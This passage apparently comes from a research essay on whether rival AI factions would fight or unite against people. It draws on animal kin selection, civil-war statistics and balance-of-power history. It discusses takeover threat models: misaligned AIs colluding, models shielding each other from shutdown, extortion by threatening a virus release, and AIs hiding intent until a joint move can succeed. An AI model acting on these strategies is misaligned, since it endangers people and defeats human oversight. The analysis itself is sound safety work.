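The fig wasp result isn't conclusive, since the 25 species gave only 16 independent comparisons and relatedness was estimated indirectly. In *Fighting in fig wasps*, Cook, Reuter and colleagues raise other possible explanations, including that brothers seldom share a fig or that males can't recognise their brothers. Results from other species also complicate Hamilton's prediction. In *Male-male lethal combat in the quasi-gregarious parasitoid Anastatus disparis*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017) found that males of another wasp species fought harder when there were more rivals or when females were present, whether or not the rivals were related. In a social spider mite, male aggression was highest at intermediate relatedness, according to *Male–male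 aggression peaks at intermediate relatedness in a social spider mite*.

Copies of one AI model could be in the fig wasps' position if they competed for a fixed supply of chips and the most successful copies received more chips. Each chip one copy gained would come at another's expense, so selection would not favor copies that spared each other. If copies instead drew on separate supplies, or could enlarge the supply by working together, selection could favor copies that helped each other.

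### Peace and conquest among Argentine ants

The closest parallel in nature to the proposed trade-off is the Argentine ant, which people have accidentally carried from South America to most of the world. In its new territories it often forms supercolonies, huge networks of nests whose workers mix freely without fighting. *Reduced genetic variation and the success of an invasive species* (Tsutsui et al., 2000) found that the native populations were more genetically diverse and that their colonies fought each other more. The paper proposed that the invaders had lost much of this diversity because so few ants founded the new populations. Ants recognise nestmates by inherited cues, so colonies with little variation could no longer tell each other apart.

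Peace among Argentine ants badly harmed other species. *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles* explains that ants that don't fight their own species can put more resources into growth, which gives them an advantage over native ants. If AI systems are like the Argentine ants and people are like the native species, AIs with fewer differences would fight each other less but be more dangerous to people.

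Later research supports the link between peace and conquest but casts doubt on the cause. Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002), in *Evolution of supercolonies*, collected ants from 33 places in southern Europe and found that they belonged to two supercolonies. The larger stretched 6,000 km, from Italy to Spain's Atlantic coast. Ants from the same supercolony never attacked each other in tests, even if they came from opposite ends of it. When the researchers put together one ant from each supercolony, at least one ant died in 235 of 241 trials.

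The European ants had lost only 28% of the gene variants found in a native population, which seemed too few to explain why they had stopped recognising foreign nests. Giraud and colleagues suggested that nests with common recognition cues met fewer enemies, wasted less on fighting and grew faster, so selection removed the rare cues until only two sets were left. Hostility depended on whether ants belonged to the same supercolony. Within the larger supercolony, ants from genetically different places were no more hostile to each other than ants from similar ones.

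Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006), in *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant*, challenged both explanations by showing that the ants also form supercolonies in their native South America, though much smaller ones, 25 to 500 metres across. The invaders may therefore not have needed to evolve a new way of living. In both native and invasive supercolonies, relatedness between nestmates was about zero relative to the rest of their supercolony, so close kinship within the nest can't explain why these ants work together.

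The invaders' success also varies. *The diminutive supercolony* (2004) reports that Argentine ants in the southeastern United States vary widely in their genetics, unlike those in California. *Intraspecific differences in the invasion success of the Argentine ant Linepithema humile* (Seko, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) reports that the reasons for the most successful supercolony's spread were still unclear, and links its success to the range of food it eats. A lack of internal fighting probably explains only part of the ants' success.

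The ants tolerate any ant that carries the right recognition cues and attack those that don't. Language models in Del Giudice and colleagues' experiments similarly formed factions around visible labels. An AI population could also avoid internal conflict even if its members shared little besides a way of recognising each other. Merging many small groups into a few large ones would remove most of the borders where fighting happens, but any fighting at the remaining borders could still be unrestrained.

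Such a peace might not last forever. Pedersen and colleagues point out that a selfish mutation can spread inside a supercolony and weaken it. In South America, neighbouring supercolonies can then wipe out the weakened one, which stops the mutation from spreading further. A supercolony thousands of kilometres long has few neighbours that could do this. An AI bloc that had defeated all its rivals might decay slowly in the same way, but it could inspect and correct its members in ways that ants can't. Even if it did decay, people would already have lost control.

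### Are AI systems each other's kin?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems because they vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. He expects kin selection to make AIs favour each other over people because they have far more in common with each other. He notes that people are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. He also warns that selection between groups makes their members kinder to each other and more vicious to outsiders, as in chimpanzees, and thinks AIs are likely to count each other as insiders and people as outsiders.

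This argument is weaker when AIs compete mainly with each other. Relatedness measures how much more alike two individuals are than chance would make them, and Pedersen and colleagues explain that the comparison should be with the population they compete against. If AIs compete with people for land and electricity, every trait AIs share counts towards their relatedness. But if ten AI lineages compete with each other for the same data centres, traits common to all ten don't give one lineage a reason to help another. Hendrycks's reasoning would then predict close cooperation within each lineage and rivalry between lineages, rather than a united front against humanity.

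A more basic problem is that AI systems with similar weights need not have similar goals. Relatedness predicts animals' inclinations fairly well because, over millions of years, selection has favoured inclinations that spread an animal's genes. Developers train AI systems to do well at tasks, and neither the training nor the instructions need give a model any reason to care about its copies. As we have seen, copies of one model can fight each other, and models with different weights can serve the same client. Cassel and colleagues found small and inconsistent favouritism between models of the same family, which also suggests that shared weights are a poor substitute for *r*.

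Kinship would matter more if AI systems that helped their copies became more common as a result. Models that protect each other from shutdown, as some have done in experiments, might survive in greater numbers. But as long as people choose which models to train and release, this behaviour could also lead a developer to retire the whole lineage.

Engineers can apply Hamilton's rule to machines without any reference to shared design. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, count costs and benefits in progress towards a robot's goal and define the relatedness of robot *i* to robot *j* as

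*r*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *w*<sub>*j*</sub>/*w*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *w* is the importance of each robot's task. If *j*'s task is twice as important as *i*'s, then *r* is 2, which is impossible in biology, and *i* should give way whenever this helps *j* by at least half of what it costs *i*. In a simulation, two robots that had to swap places would normally have blocked each other. With the rule and equally important tasks, they got past each other, and when one task mattered less, that robot backed up to let the other through.

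This kind of relatedness can make robots with nothing in common cooperate, but only because their designers decide how important each task is. Rival AI factions would each have to accept that the other's goal matters, and they could easily disagree about how much.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies natural selection to AI lineages. In its model, an AI instance can either help people or use all its resources to copy itself. Helping slows a lineage's growth in normal times. But instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable many at once, and people may choose to restore those that have helped them. Selection can therefore favour helping as a form of insurance, even if the AI never thinks about human welfare.

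Lo and Zhao derive a condition like Hamilton's rule, but it replaces relatedness between AIs with how accurately people reward helpful AIs and not selfish ones. For instance, if an AI gains 3 from a reward and loses 1 by helping, helping benefits it only if a helpful AI is at least 33 percentage points more likely than a selfish one to receive the reward. As with the fig wasps, benefits that reach every lineage don't favour helping, because they also go to the helpful lineage's competitors.

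The model covers only growth, so it doesn't predict how often lineages would fight, but it identifies what could end their reliance on people. Selection stops favouring help for humans once lineages can recover from failures well enough by themselves, or once there are so many AIs that each gets too little human support. People may also stop paying for careful evaluation, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they contribute. Lineages that no longer depended on people would resemble Hamilton's animals much more closely than today's AI systems do. Selection could then favour instances that sacrifice themselves for their own lineage but have little reason to spare people or a rival lineage competing for the same hardware.

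## What do human wars show about division and similarity between groups?

Most of the evidence on whether divided populations fight more than uniform ones comes from civil wars. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2003) counted about 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999. They conservatively estimated that these wars killed 16.2 million people, about five times the toll of wars between states.

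If differences between groups cause fighting, countries with many ethnic groups should have more civil wars. Whether they do depends partly on how researchers measure division.

### Two ways to measure division

Fractionalization is the chance that two randomly chosen members of a population belong to different groups. If group *i* makes up a share *q*<sub>*i*</sub> of the population, the chance that both people come from that group is *q*<sub>*i*</sub>², so

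fractionalization = 1 − Σ *q*<sub>*i*</sub>²,

where Σ means adding up over all the groups.

Polarization measures how close a population is to a split between two equal groups. The economist Marta Reynal-Querol's index is

polarization = 4 × Σ *q*<sub>*i*</sub>²(1 − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>).

We can also write fractionalization as the sum of *q*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>). The polarization index multiplies each term by the size of the group, so large groups count for more. The factor of 4 makes the highest possible score 1.

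In a country divided 80/20, fractionalization is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32, and polarization is 4 × (0.64 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) = 0.64.

| Population | Fractionalization | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| two equal groups | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| ten equal groups | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| two groups, 80/20 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Guatemala | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| India | 0.90 | 0.35 |

With only two groups, polarization is always twice fractionalization. The measures diverge when there are many groups. India has so many groups that two randomly chosen people usually belong to different ones, but no two groups dominate. Guatemala is 55% Ladino and 42% Maya, which is close to an even split.

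The political scientist Donald Horowitz argued in 1985 that the worst ethnic conflicts arise where a large minority faces a majority. If people vote along ethnic lines, the majority wins every election and the minority has no peaceful way to gain power. In a country of many small groups, each needs partners to have any influence, and a group that loses out in one coalition can join another. If Horowitz was right, polarization should predict civil war better than fractionalization does.

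### Which kind of division predicts civil war?

Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2005) tested this in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, using data on 138 countries in five-year periods from 1960 to 1999. After controlling for income, population, mountains, democracy and other conditions, they found that more polarized countries were more likely to be in a civil war. An increase of one standard deviation (0.24) from the average polarization score of 0.51 raised the probability of civil war by 67%. Fractionalization by itself narrowly missed statistical significance, and its estimated effect almost vanished once they included polarization.

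In an earlier version of the research, nine of the ten most polarized countries had a civil war between 1960 and 1995, compared with four of the ten most fractionalized.

Some of Montalvo and Reynal-Querol's other tests give less support to Horowitz's explanation. Neither the size of the largest minority nor the presence of a group with between 45% and 90% of the population predicted civil war. Polarization also stopped being statistically significant when they left out sub-Saharan Africa and kept fractionalization in the model. Its estimated effect fell only slightly, so the smaller sample may be the reason.

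Fearon and Laitin studied 161 countries from 1945 to 1999 and found that no kind of ethnic division had much effect on the risk of civil war. Diverse countries had more civil wars, but the difference disappeared once they allowed for income. A country with $1,000 less income per person (in 1985 dollars) had 41% higher odds of a new civil war each year. A fairly rich but diverse country had about a 5% chance of a civil war starting within five years, while a fairly poor but uniform one had about a 15% chance.

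They attribute this to how rebels fight. A few hundred guerrillas can keep a war going if they have mountains to hide in and face a weak government with bad roads and corrupt police. Ethnic grievances may motivate them, but far more countries have such grievances than have civil wars. In this account, income matters mainly as a sign of how well a state can police its territory, though poverty also makes it easier to recruit young men.

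Controlling for income could hide part of the effect of diversity if diversity helps keep countries poor. Fearon and Laitin acknowledge this possibility but say that a weak state would still be the immediate cause of the violence.

They also tested Horowitz's idea by checking whether civil wars were more common in countries with an ethnic majority and a minority of at least 8%, and found that they were not. This test is much cruder than the polarization index because countries divided 92/8 and 51/49 both meet its criteria, although their polarization scores are 0.29 and 1.00.

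Fearon and Laitin count only the start of a war, while Montalvo and Reynal-Querol count every period in which a war was going on, so polarization could matter mainly by making wars last longer. *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* reports that some researchers using other statistical models do find more new wars in fractionalized countries. It also criticizes much of this research for overlooking the role of those who control the state, since groups are often fighting over that control.

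### Public and divisible prizes

In a theory by the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray, the most dangerous kind of division depends on what the winner gets. A divisible prize, such as oil revenue, is shared among the winners, so each gets more if the winning group is small. A public prize, such as political power or religious supremacy, is worth the same to each winner no matter how many there are. Losers don't care which rival takes a divisible prize, but they do care who wins a public one, because they have to live under the winner's policies.

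For a large population, the theory says approximately that

conflict = *α* × [*λP* + (1 − *λ*)*F*].

Conflict here means the value of what the groups spend on fighting, as a fraction of what is at stake. *F* is fractionalization, and *λ* is the share of the prize that is public. *P* measures polarization, also taking into account how much each group would dislike living under each of the others. If every group dislikes all the others' rule equally, and we set that dislike at 1, *P* is a quarter of Reynal-Querol's index. *α* measures cohesion, the weight that members give to the welfare of the rest of their group. If *α* is 1, each member fights as hard as is best for the whole group.

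With *α* set at 1, the groups waste the following shares of the stakes.

| Prize | Two equal groups | Ten equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| entirely public | 25% | 9% |
| entirely divisible | 50% | 90% |

The second row matches the earlier arms contest. Small groups fight hard over oil because a few winners would each become very rich. They fight less hard over political power because each member gains no more from victory than a member of a large group would, and there are fewer members to benefit.

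Two equal groups waste more on fighting than ten equal groups do only if at least 71% of the prize is public rather than divisible. Below that share, ten groups waste more, because their extra fighting over the divisible part outweighs their reduced fighting over the public part.

In *Ethnicity and Conflict*, Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012) tested the theory on 138 countries from 1960 to 2008. They counted any conflict between a government and an organised opponent that killed at least 25 people in a year, a much lower threshold than in the earlier studies. They used the distance between groups' languages to estimate how much the groups would dislike each other's rule. Spanish and Catalan share the first seven branches of their language family tree, while Spanish and Basque share none, so by this measure a Basque minority is further from a Spanish-speaking majority than a Catalan minority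 is.

Both kinds of division, polarization and fractionalization, predicted conflict. The probability of conflict rose from about 13% to 29% between the 20th and 80th percentiles of polarization, and from about 12% to 25% between the same percentiles of fractionalization.

The researchers then estimated how public the prize was in each country. They treated it as more public where rulers had few limits on their power, since controlling such a state is worth more, and as more divisible where oil reserves per person were large. Polarization predicted conflict where the prize was mostly public, and fractionalization predicted it where the prize was mostly divisible. Once they included the interaction between each index and the type of prize, neither index had a significant effect on its own, as the theory implies.

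This is the best support for the theory, but it measures the prize indirectly, using country-level data on oil reserves and dictatorship. Rebels in an oil-rich dictatorship might want money, power or both. Mayoral and Ray (2022) later looked at individual ethnic groups and found that larger groups were more often involved in conflicts over public prizes and smaller groups in conflicts over divisible ones, which fits the theory.

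Esteban and colleagues' results also help reconcile the earlier studies. When they looked only at the start of conflicts, polarization still mattered, but the effect of fractionalization weakened or disappeared, much as Fearon and Laitin had found. So polarization affects whether wars start as well as how long they last. Their theory, though, explains only how hard groups fight, not why they start.

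The distances between groups also mattered. When the researchers defined groups purely by language, Reynal-Querol's simpler index, which treats all groups as equally different, did not predict conflict, but the version with distances still did. For AI factions, the equivalent of distance is how much worse a faction would find a rival's victory than its own. If AI systems resemble people in this respect, factions whose goals are further apart should fight harder for overall control, as the proposed trade-off implies. Judging the danger would then require knowing how far apart the factions' goals are, as well as the number and size of the factions.

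### Why similar nations fight more

For wars between countries, by contrast, *War and Relatedness* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2016) found that closely related populations are more likely to fight each other. The paper measured relatedness by genetic distance, which shows roughly how long ago two populations separated. The genes involved have no known effect on behaviour and are used only to estimate that time. Populations that separated recently tend to have more similar cultures and tastes.

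A 2013 working-paper version of the study covers 13,175 pairs of countries from 1816 to 2001. Of these pairs, 744 had at least one military conflict, and 275 fought a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths. More than half of the wars were in the most closely related quarter of pairs, and only ten were in the least related quarter. Seven of those ten involved South Africa, which counts as genetically distant from Europe even though people of European descent ran its government for most of the period.

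Geography explains much of this pattern, because neighbours are usually related and also have more to fight about. Without controls for geography, an increase of one standard deviation in genetic distance was associated with a 69% lower probability of conflict. With those controls, the probability was 24% lower, a fall from about 5.6% of pairs of countries to 4.3%. Some of the remaining effect may come from unmeasured forms of contact. But the effect also appears among European countries alone, among pairs with no European member, and in the years after the Cold War, so the two world wars can't fully explain it.

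Spolaore and Wacziarg give the example of two people in a room with a chicken sandwich and a ham sandwich. If both prefer chicken, they may fight over it, but if one prefers ham, they can both be happy. If the two share a television, however, they have a reason to fight over the remote control only if their tastes in programmes differ. Similar tastes therefore cause conflict over *rival* goods, which one person can have only if the other doesn't, and prevent it over public goods.

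In one model, a prize is equally likely to be of type A or type B, and two states go to war only if both prefer the type on offer. States that always have the same preference fight half the time, while states with unrelated preferences fight a quarter of the time. Most wars between countries have been about rival goods such as land, cities and resources, so the model predicts more wars between similar nations.

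This explains why similar countries have more disputes, but not why they fight instead of dividing the prize, which was Fearon's puzzle. The main model in the working paper leaves out peaceful bargaining, though an extension includes it.

The 2016 paper adds a second explanation, that rulers prefer to conquer people like their own because a similar population is easier to govern. This probably matters much less for AI. A faction that captured a data centre could delete the models running there and install copies of itself, so it would have little reason to care how similar those models were to it.

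### Diversity within countries

Within countries, diversity seems to increase conflict. In *Diversity and Conflict*, Arbatli, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) studied genetic differences between individuals within a population, including members of the same ethnic group. They found that more diverse populations had a higher risk of civil conflict and more intense conflicts. One outcome they examined, described in their supplement, was how often new civil conflicts broke out in each country after 1960.

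Wars move people around, so past wars could have caused present-day diversity. The researchers therefore used differences in diversity that arose mostly when humans spread out from Africa tens of thousands of years ago. The small groups that founded each new settlement carried only part of the existing variation with them, so populations farther along the route are less diverse today. Recent wars cannot have caused these differences. But distance from Africa is also correlated with climate, disease and colonial history, and it is hard to be sure that a statistical model accounts for all of them.

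Arbatli and colleagues suggest that diversity leads to conflict by reducing trust and by making people disagree about public goods and how much wealth to redistribute. This fits the television example well. People in one country have to live under the same laws, so they may fight over differences in taste, while separate countries can each have their own laws and fight mainly over land. Spolaore and Wacziarg generalize this in *The Political Economy of Heterogeneity and Conflict*, arguing that dissimilar groups fight more over public goods and similar groups fight more over rival goods, such as land. Both findings could therefore be right, even though one links war to similarity and the other links it to diversity.

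### From ethnic groups to AI factions

Similar goals should cause conflict between AI copies that each want computing power for themselves, just as two people who like the same food might fight over one sandwich. They should prevent conflict between copies that want the same state of the world, just as two people who like the same shows can share a television.

The peace between dissimilar nations gives little reason to expect peace between AIs with different goals. Dissimilar nations have less to fight over because people with different tastes can be satisfied with different things. But AIs with unrelated final goals would probably still want the same chips and electricity, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of both. They might therefore fight over rival goods about as much as selfish copies would, and they might also fight over how to run the world.

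Control of the future is partly a public prize and partly a divisible one. Land, energy and computing power can be divided, and factions that could each defend a share might settle for that share. But as long as one winner could decide everything, including who gets the chips and whether its rivals can keep running, control of the future is more like control of a state than ownership of an oil field.

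If AI factions behaved like ethnic groups, the most dangerous arrangement would be two large factions of equal size. However, Esteban and Ray's reason for this may not apply to AI. In their model, large groups fight harder for a public prize because more people will enjoy it. An AI faction that wants the world arranged in a certain way has just as much at stake with ten copies as with ten million. If every faction has the same stake whatever its size, a public prize works like a divisible one in the model, and ten equal factions waste 90% of it, compared with 50% for two. The original result would still hold for factions whose copies each benefit from victory, for example because each wants to go on running.

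Horowitz's reason applies better. A faction facing a single stronger rival has no one to ally with. If there are ten factions, each can look for allies, and a potential attacker has to consider which side the others will take. This depends on the factions staying independent. If ten equal factions formed two alliances of five, polarization would rise from 0.36 to 1.00, even though no system's goals had changed.

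The sizes of AI factions could also change much faster than those of ethnic groups, which usually take generations to shift. Suppose one faction has 80% of the computing power and another has 20%. If the smaller one quadrupled its hardware in a year and the larger one added none, they would be equal, and polarization would rise from 0.64 to 1.00. The change might be more dangerous than the equality, because it could lead the larger faction to start a preventive war. The studies of ethnic division provide almost no evidence about this, since the researchers treat each country's ethnic make-up as fixed.

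Human groups also have trouble getting members to risk their lives for a benefit that everyone will share, while AI copies with identical goals would have much less trouble. In Esteban and Ray's theory, this greater cohesion makes fighting over both kinds of prize more intense.

All of these studies are observational, because nobody can assign ethnic groups to countries at random. A few choices about which groups to include, or which deaths to count when defining a war, can change whether a result is statistically significant. Ethnic groups also share human motives, such as fear of death and concern for children, which may limit what they demand and how long they fight, but we don't know what would limit an AI faction.

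Fearon and Laitin's findings may be more useful for AI than any index of division. In their data, a state's ability to police its territory seemed to affect the risk of civil war much more than how divided its people were. The equivalent for AI would be how well humans can detect unauthorised computing, cut off its power and punish attacks. This could help prevent both a joint takeover and conflict between AI systems, because a civil war is usually a joint uprising against a government as well as a fight between groups.

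Division may make such an uprising harder to organise. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found that at a given level of religious polarization, countries with more religious fractionalization had fewer civil wars, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. They suggest that rebels from many groups have more trouble coordinating. Sri Lanka and South Korea had the same religious polarization score (0.72), but South Korea was much more fractionalized (0.79 against 0.49) and had no civil war in the period. This comparison is weak evidence because it covers only two countries and South Korea was also becoming rich.

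A reasonable hypothesis is that AI systems are most likely to fight over who controls everything when they form two blocs of similar strength with very different goals. More factions would probably mean more fighting over chips and power plants, but might make a decisive war for control less likely as long as the factions could keep changing allies. To test this, researchers would have to measure how much computing power each bloc controls and which systems would fight on its side. Counting models or developers could be very misleading, because systems from ten developers might form two blocs, while copies of one developer's model might form several.

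## How would a conflict between AI systems affect people?

If two blocs of AI systems fought for control, they could harm people unintentionally by attacking infrastructure that people also rely on. Data centres often get their electricity from the same power stations as hospitals and water pumps, so a bloc trying to shut down its rival's computers could black out a city.

The fighting might also spread before anyone could arrange a truce. Hammond and colleagues think AI systems could help settle conflicts, for example by mediating or by monitoring agreements, but warn that handing decisions to AI agents could make conflicts start faster and grow larger. If the factions had human allies, ordinary armies might join in. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

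Preparing for war could harm people even if no war followed. In the arms contest described earlier, five factions together spent 80 competing for a prize worth 100. Much of what AI factions would use to arm themselves is land, chips and electricity that people now own or use. A faction that paid people fairly for these might fall behind one that took them without paying.

Factions could also use people as hostages. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that extortion favours callous groups, because a group that values many human lives can't credibly threaten to destroy them. Suppose a misaligned faction threatens to release a virus unless an aligned AI hands over half its computing power. The aligned AI may give in, and it can't credibly make the same threat in return. But if neither faction cared about people, neither could gain from such a threat. An aligned AI among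 misaligned ones therefore gives people an ally, but it also gives the misaligned AIs a reason to threaten people.

Finally, a war could leave one faction in control with no rival to restrain it. The harm would depend on how much people are protected by having several powerful AIs instead of one.

### Are several powers safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude in *The Polarity Problem* that people would be safer with several superintelligent AIs than with one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of living under an aligned one. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can advocate for people. Even with few aligned AIs, people might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

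The argument assumes that there are many AIs and that developers don't all succeed or fail at alignment together. With only ten AIs, the chance that none is aligned is about 35% if their alignment is independent, and closer to 90% if Hubinger is right that it isn't. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument also requires the aligned AIs to form a "critical mass", but they don't say how many AIs that would take.

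The argument also assumes that the population of AIs lasts. Suppose that ten equally strong AIs, one of them aligned, fight until only one is left. The winner has a 10% chance of being the aligned one, the same chance people had with a single AI, but now people also have to survive the war. If the misaligned AIs gain so much from extortion that the aligned one is only half as likely to win as each of the others, its chance falls to about 5%.

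Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could become a "civilian casualty" of long wars between AIs. They add that if such wars are likely enough, a single gamble on one AI's values might be safer. Suppose that people survive among several AIs unless a war kills everyone, and that they survive under a single AI only if it is aligned, which has a 10% chance. If the chance of a fatal war is 2% a year, people's chance of surviving among several AIs falls to 10% after about 114 years, and after that the single AI would have been the better gamble. At 0.2% a year, this takes about 1,150 years. The case for several AIs is therefore much stronger if they eventually reach a stable peace.

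### What would a faction leave people?

That calculation treats a single misaligned AI as fatal. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) disputes this with a model in which a misaligned AI wants zinc that people produce. The AI is too strong for people to punish, but it can't take anything from the territory of equally strong rivals. If it takes everything people have, they move some of their production to a rival's territory.

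Suppose that taking everything brings the AI 100 now but only 20 in each later period, because many people have left. Taking a moderate share brings 60 every period. If the AI values the next period's income at *δ* times this period's, it does better to show restraint when

*δ* × (100 − 20) ≥ 100 − 60,

that is, when *δ* is at least one half.

Thompson reaches the same condition for an AI that has no rivals. People can't leave, but they have little reason to keep producing once they have lost everything. So in this model, people can escape the worst outcome under a single AI as long as it is patient. With rival AIs, people mainly get better terms, because they can move to wherever an AI takes less.

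In a war, a faction that expects to lose a territory soon has little reason to leave its people anything. With a *δ* of 0.9, the AI in the example shows restraint, but if it has only an even chance of still holding the territory in the next period, it should value next period's income from it at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of today's, and it does better to take everything now. Thompson also considers AIs with such a weak hold on people's output that each gets only one chance to take it. People could then refuse to produce more than they need to live on until an AI pays them in advance. This might work with an AI willing to wait for its zinc, but a faction that expects an attack next week would probably look for zinc elsewhere.

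The model also assumes that AIs want what people make. Thompson bases this on comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than people at everything might leave mining to them and use its own computing power for harder work. But people need food, land and energy. If an AI could get more from those resources than from people's work, it would have no economic reason to keep people alive. A war would make that more likely because the resources would be more valuable to the factions.

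### How long would AI factions need people?

A more basic reason for AIs to keep people alive is that computers need physical maintenance. Cotra, who works at METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Such a population would need robots to run power plants, mine quartz and build chip factories. AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would eventually shut down.

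In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AIs will be self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years below 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. Cotra thinks software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do, and software is improving quickly. Lee replies that robots still lack anything like a human hand and break down too often to be economical. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is also known only to its workers, although Cotra expects AIs to learn it through training and experiment.

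Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI civilisation would need in the meantime. Cotra finds it plausible that robots could do nearly all the physical work, with only thousands of people filling the gaps. Lee thinks it would need perhaps tens of millions, because mines and telephone poles all over the world need someone nearby to fix them. Even Lee's figure is under 1% of the world's population.

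People could lose their freedom even if AIs still needed them. Cotra notes that AIs could control the world while relying on human labour, and Lee can imagine a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them. In a war, being needed could also put people in danger. If a faction depends on the engineers who run its power stations, its rivals gain by killing or capturing those engineers.

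### Could people hold the balance?

People might do better if the AI factions needed them as allies. Suppose faction A has 45% of total military strength, faction B has 40% and people have 15%, and any side with more than half can impose its will. Neither faction can win alone, but people's support would give either one a majority. People could therefore ask for much more than their strength would otherwise bring, as a small party can when either of two large ones needs it to form a government. But once A has more than half, it no longer needs people, and they are too weak to save B. A and B could also combine their 85% and ignore people.

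Weaker peoples have sometimes played stronger rivals off against each other. *From borderlands to borders* (Adelman and Aron, 1999) uses "borderlands" for the contested zones between colonial domains in North America. Native peoples tried to keep these zones open because competition between empires gave them room to negotiate. From 1701, for example, the Iroquois stayed formally neutral between Britain and France for decades, and both powers courted them. *Negotiating with the Neighbors*, an American Historical Association conference panel on the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries, describes both Native and Euro-American peoples as adept at playing imperial interests off against one another. But this advantage depended on the rivalry. When France gave up most of its North American territory in 1763, the peoples who had relied on it as a counterweight to Britain lost much of their bargaining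 power.

Between the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 and the turn of the century, European powers divided up most of Africa without going to war with each other over it. According to the American Economic Association, they designed the borders in European capitals when they knew little about local conditions. *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa* (Michalopoulos and Papaioannou, 2016) compared ethnic groups that these borders split with groups they left whole. The two sets of groups were similar except in the size of their homelands and the area under water, but political violence was more frequent, more severe and longer-lasting in the divided homelands. The comparison doesn't measure the harm of colonisation itself, since Europeans colonised both sets of groups. It suggests that a peaceful deal between stronger powers can do generations of harm to the people it ignores.

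The African case is closer to what Ruthenis expects from misaligned AIs, which could negotiate with each other much faster than with people. The American case is more hopeful, but the empires there needed Native peoples as allies, trading partners and guides. AI factions would need people less as they became more self-sufficient. People's leverage also depends on the factions staying at odds, so the arrangement that gives people the most influence carries a constant risk of war.

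People would also have to act together. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* mentions a balance-of-power strategy but says it is difficult to formalise. It also describes how human groups might compete for an AI's loyalty by offering it rewards. In the example above, if a third of people's strength supported A and the rest supported B, each side would have half of the total strength. People would then be on both sides of the war, and their support would not decide it.

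### Would people get a warning?

People could prepare much better for a takeover or a conflict between AI systems if the systems first made visible, failed attempts to gain power. Hubinger doubted that this would happen, since misaligned systems with similar goals could wait and then act together. Even a system about to be replaced would not need to hurry, because it could expect its successor to have much the same goals.

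Shah expected visible failures anyway. Some systems would be too incompetent to hide their actions, some would get caught trying to deceive people, and researchers might demonstrate the problem themselves. Similar goals would mainly rule out warnings in which one AI exposes another. Shah saw no reason for systems to go straight from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a perfect joint plot. Another participant replied that a ship's crew planning a mutiny may gain strength gradually but has enough sense to keep quiet until it can win.

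Hubinger and Shah disagreed partly about what counts as a warning. Hubinger meant a system already in use that causes obvious harm, while Shah also counted evidence from laboratories. Shah gave separate estimates for warnings of different severity, assuming that progress is gradual and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AIs could do damage of that severity.

| Type of warning | Shah's estimate |
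|---|---|
| minor damage, such as an assistant lying to avoid an unfamiliar tool | 95% |
| acts comparable to crimes, such as embezzling a company's money | 90% |
| major damage that would be huge news | 60% |
| a failed attempt to take over the world | 20% |

Shah left out of the last row any attempt that other AIs stopped, since by then people would probably have lost meaningful control.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has argued that rivalry would force AIs to attack people too early. On this view, an AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips is a mortal threat to one that wants to fill it with pencils, so each has to worry about new rivals as well as people. An AI's chance of getting what it wants is roughly its chance of defeating people divided by the number of competing AIs. Suppose its chance of defeating people starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number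 of competitors grows by half. The AI's overall chance rises to about 7% over six or seven years, so it waits. If its chance of defeating people instead grows by half every year while the number of competitors doubles, its overall chance falls by a quarter every year. It should then attack immediately, even though it will almost certainly fail. Weak AIs that improve slowly would therefore be the most likely to give people a warning, in the form of a failed attack.

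This argument assumes that the winner takes everything and that AIs can't make lasting deals to share the prize. It also assumes that a new version of a model has different enough goals to count as a rival, which Hubinger denies. If each argument is right about the kind of AIs it describes, people would get more warnings from AIs with conflicting goals than from AIs with similar ones.

Some of those warnings would themselves be disasters. The same writer suggests that an AI might arrange for a competitor to carry out an attack that killed hundreds or thousands of people, so that frightened governments would slow the development of new rivals. It could also inform on its competitors to win people's trust, which would warn people with much less harm.

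In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents attacked together, which is the kind of visible misbehaviour Shah expected. It doesn't refute Hubinger, because more capable agents might have waited.

### Why alignment would not be enough

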